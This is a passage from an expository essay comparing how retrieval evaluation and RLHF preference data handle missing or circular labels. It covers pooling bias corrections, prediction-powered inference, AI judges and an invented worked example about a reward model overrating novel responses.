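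Suppose an outside judge labels the new pairs instead, and chooses 300 words 40% of the time when people would do so 27% of the time. The curve then peaks at about 221 words, close to the true peak of 200. An inaccurate judge can still be useful, as long as its errors differ from those already in the data.

Circular labels can still improve a policy, because a policy rarely learns everything in the old data. In a separate comparison by Singhal and colleagues, the fixed reward model trained on 50,000 old pairs labelled fresh responses for DPO training. In all four tasks, the resulting policies scored higher than policies trained by DPO on the old pairs. The new labels added no information about preferences, but they helped the policies learn more of what the old labels contained, as in the experiments of Tang and colleagues.

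Singhal and colleagues also tested a more circular version of D2PO, in which the policy labelled its own responses and then trained on those labels. It failed to learn two of the four tasks and did poorly on a third, but it did better than all the other methods on the fourth. They suspect that the policy's noisy labels corrupted its ability to judge. Keeping the judge separate and training it only on gold labels avoided this.

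The earlier experiment in which UMBRELA both reordered and scored the 2024 TREC systems' results shows how circularity distorts retrieval evaluation. According to Clarke and Dietz, tau with the human ranking fell from about 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the two evaluations disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. That figure is noisy because it covers only five systems, but it is consistent with the inflated scores they received.

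The same experiment also supports the best reply to the circularity argument, because the reordering improved the systems' results by human judgment. In a real submission, Clarke's team reordered the track's baseline run with a different language-model prompt, and the run rose from ninth place to fourth in the human evaluation. The models' judgments therefore contained information about relevance that the systems' own rankings lacked. Evaluation became circular when UMBRELA supplied both the final ranking and the labels used to score it. For preference data, this suggests that a stronger or differently trained model can usefully label a drifted policy's responses, but that the developer should not use the same model to decide whether the policy has improved.

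Using a different model for that decision helps only if the two make different mistakes. The JPMorganChase researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejudge all 18,870 documents in their TREC-COVID pool. It disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 27% of the individual grades, but the two judges ranked 89% of system pairs in the same order by nDCG@10, compared with only 78% for GPT-4.1 and the human experts. Companies train their models on similar text and often with similar methods, so judges from different companies may make the same errors. Detecting those shared errors would require some human labels on the new responses.

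## The remedies of the two fields side by side

Neither field can label everything, so both have developed remedies for missing labels, most of which have a rough counterpart in the other field. Whether they work depends mainly on why the labels are missing.

### Why labels are missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. In the first, labels are missing completely at random, which means that an item's chance of being labeled does not depend on the item. This happens when a developer can afford to label only 10,000 of 100,000 pairs and chooses them at random. It also happens in random deletion experiments.

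Sometimes an item's chance of being labelled depends only on its recorded features. Statisticians call this, confusingly, "missing at random". Suppose annotators labelled half of the short answers and a tenth of the long ones, choosing at random within each group. Counting each labelled long answer five times as much as each labelled short one restores the original proportions of short and long answers.

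Labels can also be missing for reasons tied to quality that the records don't show. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* kept a fresh pair only if three annotators agreed on it. The responses in the discarded pairs were presumably closer in quality, so a reward model's accuracy on the remaining pairs would overstate its accuracy on all the fresh pairs.

Pooled relevance judgments have gaps of this last kind. In AQUAINT, for example, relevant documents with few title words were less likely to enter the pool. Unjudged documents are also less likely to be relevant than judged ones, because every pooled system ranked them low or missed them.

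Preference data have an advantage in principle, because the old policy drew its responses at random, with probabilities that anyone with the model can compute. Among responses with exactly the same text, whether one has a label is unrelated to its quality. But long responses rarely match exactly, so a developer has to group them by something simpler, such as length or reward-model score. Training favours responses that the reward model overrates, so a new response with a score of 2 is probably worse than a labelled old response with the same score. Whether a response has a label is then related to its quality, even within a score group.

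Records can also show why labels are missing without helping to fill the gap. If annotators labelled every answer under 300 words and none above, length fully explains which answers lack labels, but there are no labelled long answers to weight more heavily.

### Six pairs of remedies

| Retrieval | Preference data | What the remedies assume about the missing labels | Gaps they can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
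| Counting unjudged documents as not relevant | KL penalty, pessimistic scores | Most would be unfavourable, or at least too risky to count on | Tied to quality, if the unlabelled items are mostly bad |
| Condensed lists | Tests or training restricted to familiar responses | They would resemble the existing labels | Completely at random |
| Inferred metrics | Importance weighting | Known probabilities explain which are missing, and every kind of item has some labels | Explained by the records |
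| Score bounds | Ensemble disagreement | Bounds assume nothing; ensembles assume that their members make different mistakes | Any, for bounds; uncertain for ensembles |
| Predicted judgments | AI labels | The text reveals quality in a way the model has already learned | Explained by the text |
| Adding new systems to the pool | On-policy labelling | Nothing, since people supply the labels | Any, for the systems or policy sampled |

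The pairing in the first row is loose. Retrieval researchers who give an unjudged document no credit treat it as not relevant, an assumption Soboroff says is "clearly" untrue. The KL penalty requires no such assumption, because it depends on distance from the initial policy rather than quality, and a high enough score can outweigh it. Pessimistic scores are a closer match because they directly lower the value of responses on which the reward models disagree.

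Condensed lists leave out unjudged documents, much as familiar-only tests leave out unfamiliar responses. Inferred metrics and importance weighting use similar mathematics, but retrieval researchers choose their sampling probabilities in advance and can avoid tiny ones, while a developer has to accept the old policy's probabilities. Ordinary pools don't have sampling probabilities, so *Can Deep Effectiveness Metrics Be Evaluated Using Shallow Judgment Pools?* (2017) adjusts scores topic by topic without them.

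Bounds and ensembles are the least alike. A bound holds even if every unlabelled item turns out as badly as possible, whereas an ensemble can be unanimous and wrong. The closest retrieval counterpart to an ensemble is probably a method that Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections*, developed to tell researchers when old judgments are not enough. It predicts the probability pᵢ that each unjudged document is relevant, using features such as its similarity to judged documents, and then calculates a confidence interval for the new system's score. For precision in the first k results, the variance is

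(1/k²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where judged documents contribute nothing. Suppose four of a system's first ten results are unjudged. If each has a 20% chance of being relevant, the standard deviation is 0.08. If the model gives each a 2% chance, it is 0.03. A wide interval is a warning that the collection needs more judgments, but a model that is wrongly confident produces a narrow one.

Carterette and colleagues also explain that the hardest systems to evaluate are those that find many known relevant documents but also return many unjudged ones, because such systems could be excellent or mediocre. A system that misses most of the known relevant documents is easier to evaluate, since it is unlikely to have found many unknown ones and is almost certainly bad. Successful training is likely to produce a policy that resembles the harder case, with familiar responses that are good and other responses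 that are new.

The two fields use closely similar machine-made labels. All of these labels extrapolate, and Zhao describes a reward model's inferences as underdetermined outside the coverage of its data.

New human labels don't require assumptions about the old gaps, but people still have to choose what to label. *Fixed-Cost Pooling Strategies* (2021) compared 22 ways of choosing documents on nine TREC collections and found that the choice significantly affected the cost of building an unbiased collection. Developers usually just label samples from the current policy. Their labels also go out of date faster than search judgments, because a policy usually keeps training after its outputs are labeled, while a search system stays the same after assessors judge its results.

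### Measuring the bias on a few topics

In *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*, Webber and Park (2009) proposed a remedy that measures how much missing judgments lower a new system's score, regardless of why the judgments are missing.

A researcher could estimate this loss from leave-out tests on the pooled systems, but the estimate would be right only if the new system resembled them. Webber and Park instead have assessors fully judge the results of all the systems, old and new, on a small common set of topics. In outline, the procedure is:

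1. Score the new system on the old topics with the old judgments.
2. On each common topic, score it once with all the judgments and once as if it had not contributed to the pool.
3. Average the difference over the common topics.
4. Add that average to the score from step 1.

As a formula,

adjusted score = S + (1/m) · Σ (Fₜ − Pₜ),

where S is the score on the old topics, m is the number of common topics, and Fₜ and Pₜ are the scores on common topic t with and without the new system's contribution to the pool.

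The AQUAINT run sab05ror1 shows why this can work better than a leave-out estimate. According to Buckley and colleagues, its MAP was 0.266 but would have been 0.202 if it had not contributed to the pool. The average loss in the leave-out test was 3.2%, and correcting for that loss would have raised 0.202 only to 0.209. Suppose a researcher had instead picked ten of the 50 topics at random and paid assessors to judge the run's new documents for those alone. This would have taken at most 550 judgments instead of 2,750, and the expected correction would have been the full 0.064. If the loss varied between topics with a standard deviation of 0.08, the corrected score would have had a standard error of about 0.02.

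Ten topics can be enough because the run's unique relevant documents came from most of the topics. If the whole loss had come from two of the 50, a random ten would have missed both 64% of the time. When Webber and Park tested the adjustment by resampling from TREC collections, it markedly reduced the error even with relatively few common topics, and adding more reduced it further.

The adjustment works even when gaps are tied to quality because it relies on a random choice of topics rather than documents. However, the common topics must resemble the old ones, and the pools must be similar. If the old pools were shallower, the bias on the old topics would be larger than the measured bias. The adjustment also corrects only the average score. It can't identify the missing relevant documents on the other 40 topics or show which of those topics the system was underrated on.

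*System Scoring Using Partial Prior Information* (Ravana, Park and Moffat) uses new judgments differently. It blends scores from an older, incompletely judged set of queries with scores from a few new, fully judged ones, aiming for a better ranking of systems than the new queries would give alone.

Other corrections need no new judgments. Lipani, Lupu and Hanbury (2016), in *The Curious Incidence of Bias Corrections in the Pool*, examine methods that estimate the bias in precision by measuring a new run's effect on the runs in the pool. *The Solitude of Relevant Documents in the Pool* (2016) considers how likely each pooled run was to contribute new relevant documents and uses the pattern across runs to predict what a new run would have added. On 15 collections, its estimates were closer to the original scores than those of any other method at the time. But these methods base their estimates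 on systems already in the pool, so they could still correct the score of an outlier such as sab05ror1 by too little.

### Prediction-powered inference

The same idea is now common in machine learning. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a researcher who has a few trusted labels and a model that can cheaply predict the rest. Using the predictions as if they were labels gives a precise answer that may be wrong, while ignoring them wastes information. Prediction-powered inference uses the trusted labels to measure the model's average error and then subtracts it:

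estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(unlabelled item) − (1/n) · Σ [f(labelled item) − label].

Here f is the model's prediction, N is the large number of unlabelled items, and n is the small number of labelled ones. The standard error is

√(σ²_error / n + σ²_prediction / N),

where σ²_error is the variance of the differences between predictions and labels, and σ²_prediction is the variance of the predictions themselves. When N is very large, the precision depends almost entirely on the labelled sample.

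Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long called this estimate of an average the difference estimator. Webber and Park's adjustment has essentially the same form, with a score computed with the old judgments as the prediction and the common topics as the labelled sample.

The correction is valid however inaccurate the model is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of distribution shift, but the basic version needs a random sample of the items in question. The model also must not have trained on the labelled sample, because its errors there would then be unusually small.

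A bad model can still make the estimate less precise. For a yes-or-no question such as "Did the new policy win?", the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that σ²_error equals the rate at which the judge and people disagree, minus the square of the judge's average bias. Human labels alone have a variance of at most 0.25. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons between language models' responses. Its disagreement rate of 0.32 is above 0.25, so unless its average bias was large, the full correction would give a noisier estimate than ignoring GPT-5.2. The paper's remedy is to train a classifier that predicts where the judge and people will agree, and to use it to filter the judge's labels.

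A simpler solution is to give a weak judge less weight. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimate a win rate as

human average − α · (judge's average on the human-labelled pairs − judge's average on all pairs).

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best α is the covariance between the judge's and people's labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels, using the best α multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², so a developer needs a fraction ρ² fewer human labels for the same precision. A small pilot sample is enough to estimate this reduction in advance.

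Zhou and colleagues measured the saving using human votes from Chatbot Arena and MT Bench, a smaller set of human comparisons between six models.

| Judge | Human labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Human labels saved, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| The same Skywork model, fine-tuned on these datasets | 24.8% | 12.6% |

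Even GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Skywork model gave win rates with large errors when used without human labels. Combining them with human labels made the bias negligible but only modestly reduced the number of human labels needed. A much stronger judge may not reduce it much further. If the judge's labels and the human labels are each evenly split, GPT-5.2's 68% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 and saves 13% of the human labels. Even a second person who agreed with the first 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's labellers did, would save only 21%.

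The fine-tuned result is also evidence that old human labels remain useful. To test each language model, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the judge, Skywork, only on comparisons between the other models. The saving on Chatbot Arena still tripled, so human choices between those models' responses helped to predict choices about a model the judge had not trained on. But the Arena models were fairly similar to one another, and none had trained against this judge.

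Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied the method to search. On a shopping benchmark with 30 human-labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 more queries lowered the standard error of precision in the first four results from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give alone. The judgments cost $946, but 3,000 queries gave almost the same standard error and would have cost about $47 at the same rate. In a commercial search system, 100 human labels and 8,400 machine judgments together ranked three versions correctly, as a later test on customers confirmed. The machine judgments alone could not separate the versions because they inflated all three scores by similar amounts.

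Very small samples still leave a lot of uncertainty. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models on question-answering benchmarks with 5% of the items labelled. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.77 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but the 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 0.89.

### One invented case

To compare the remedies, suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's responses to the old policy's. Of the new policy's responses, 40% are of a familiar kind, well represented in the old preference dataset, and 60% are of a novel kind that the dataset lacks.

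| Kind of response | Share | True win rate | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40% | 60% | 61% |
| Novel | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 51% | 69.4% |

The reward model's overall prediction is 18.4 points too high. A test on held-out old pairs would not detect this error, because the model's predictions for familiar responses are almost exactly right.

| Remedy | Estimated win rate |
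|---|---|
| Count every novel response as a loss | 24% |
| Drop the novel responses | about 60% |
| Give bounds | 24–84% |
| Reweight the old labels | about 60%, with no labelled novel response to reweight |
| Use an ensemble whose members predict 70–80% for novel responses | 66–72% |
| Use the reward model's predictions as labels | 69.4% |
| Label 100 random responses from the new policy | 51%, with a standard error of 5 points |
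| Use those 100 labels to correct the reward model | 51%, with a standard error of about 4–5 points |

The bounds contain the true value but are too wide to support a conclusion. The ensemble's range is much narrower but excludes the true value, because all of its members were trained on one set of old pairs. Carterette and colleagues' intervals would also exclude it if their model made the same mistake. With 600 novel responses out of 1,000, each with a predicted 75% chance of winning, the interval would run from about 67% to 71%.

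Importance weighting could be used if the old policy had occasionally written novel responses. If ten of 10,000 labelled responses had been novel, each of the ten would need a weight of 600. The estimate would be right on average, but its standard error would be about 9 points, almost twice that of an estimate from 100 fresh labels.

The KL penalty changes the policy rather than estimating its win rate. Suppose a stronger penalty lowers the share of novel responses from 60% to 20% and leaves the quality of each kind unchanged. The true win rate rises from 51% to 57%. If people had liked the novel responses as much as the reward model predicted, the same penalty would have lowered the win rate from 69% to 63%. The penalty helps here only because the novel responses are worse than the others.

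A random sample of 100 fresh responses would contain about 40 familiar ones, with 24 wins, and 60 novel ones, with 27 wins. The 95% interval for the overall win rate runs from 41% to 61%, so the sample can't establish whether the new policy is better than the old one. But it rules out 69.4%, and it shows that the error comes from the novel responses.

The developer can also use these labels to correct the reward model's estimate of the win rate. Over a large number of unlabelled responses, the reward model's average prediction is 69.4%. On the labelled sample, its predictions exceed the human win rate by an expected 18.4 points. Subtracting this difference removes nearly all of the bias and gives 51%. If the reward model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with people's choices and the developer weights them optimally, including them reduces the standard error from 5.0 to 4.3 points,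 the same as having 133 labels instead of 100.

The sample must come from the new policy. If the developer took 100 old pairs with familiar responses, the reward model's measured error would be only 1 point, and the corrected estimate would be 68.4%. Divekar lists this kind of shift between labelled and unlabelled queries as a limitation of the method.

The old data can still reduce the number of fresh labels needed. If the developer can tell familiar responses from novel ones and trusts the 60% win rate that the old labels give for familiar responses, all 100 fresh labels can go to novel responses. Combining the novel responses' win rate with the old figure gives an overall standard error of 3.0 points. Labeling randomly sampled responses instead would take about 280 labels to reach the same precision. It would still be wise to label a few familiar responses, in case the annotators' standards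 have changed.

### Correcting the training signal

The developer can't work out how to train the policy just from knowing that the reward model scores 18.4 points too high on average, because subtracting a constant from every score would not change what the policy learns.

The developer could instead lower the reward for novel responses until their predicted win rate falls from 75% to 45%. That would change the policy, and in this case improve it, by shifting probability to familiar responses. But the correction may be accurate only on average. If half of the novel responses win 75% of the time and the other half win 15%, the average is 45%, but the corrected prediction is 30 points too low for the better half and 30 points too high for the worse half.

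If the reward model happens to score the bad half slightly higher, further training will favour that half. Once bad responses make up nine-tenths of the novel ones, the true win rate for novel responses is 21%, but the corrected reward still predicts about 45%. The original estimate of 51% was correct for the policy the developer sampled, but the same correction fails as a training signal because training changes which responses the policy writes.

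Training takes far more labels than evaluation because it requires ranking individual responses correctly, while evaluation requires only one average. Estimating the win rates of 20 kinds of response, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points, would take about 2,000 labels. The policy could still exploit differences within each kind or produce a kind outside the 20.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels is a better remedy than adjusting its scores, because the model can learn which novel responses people dislike. The developer can't also use those labels to measure the retrained model's error, since it will fit them unusually well. That requires a separate random sample, and another after the next round of training.
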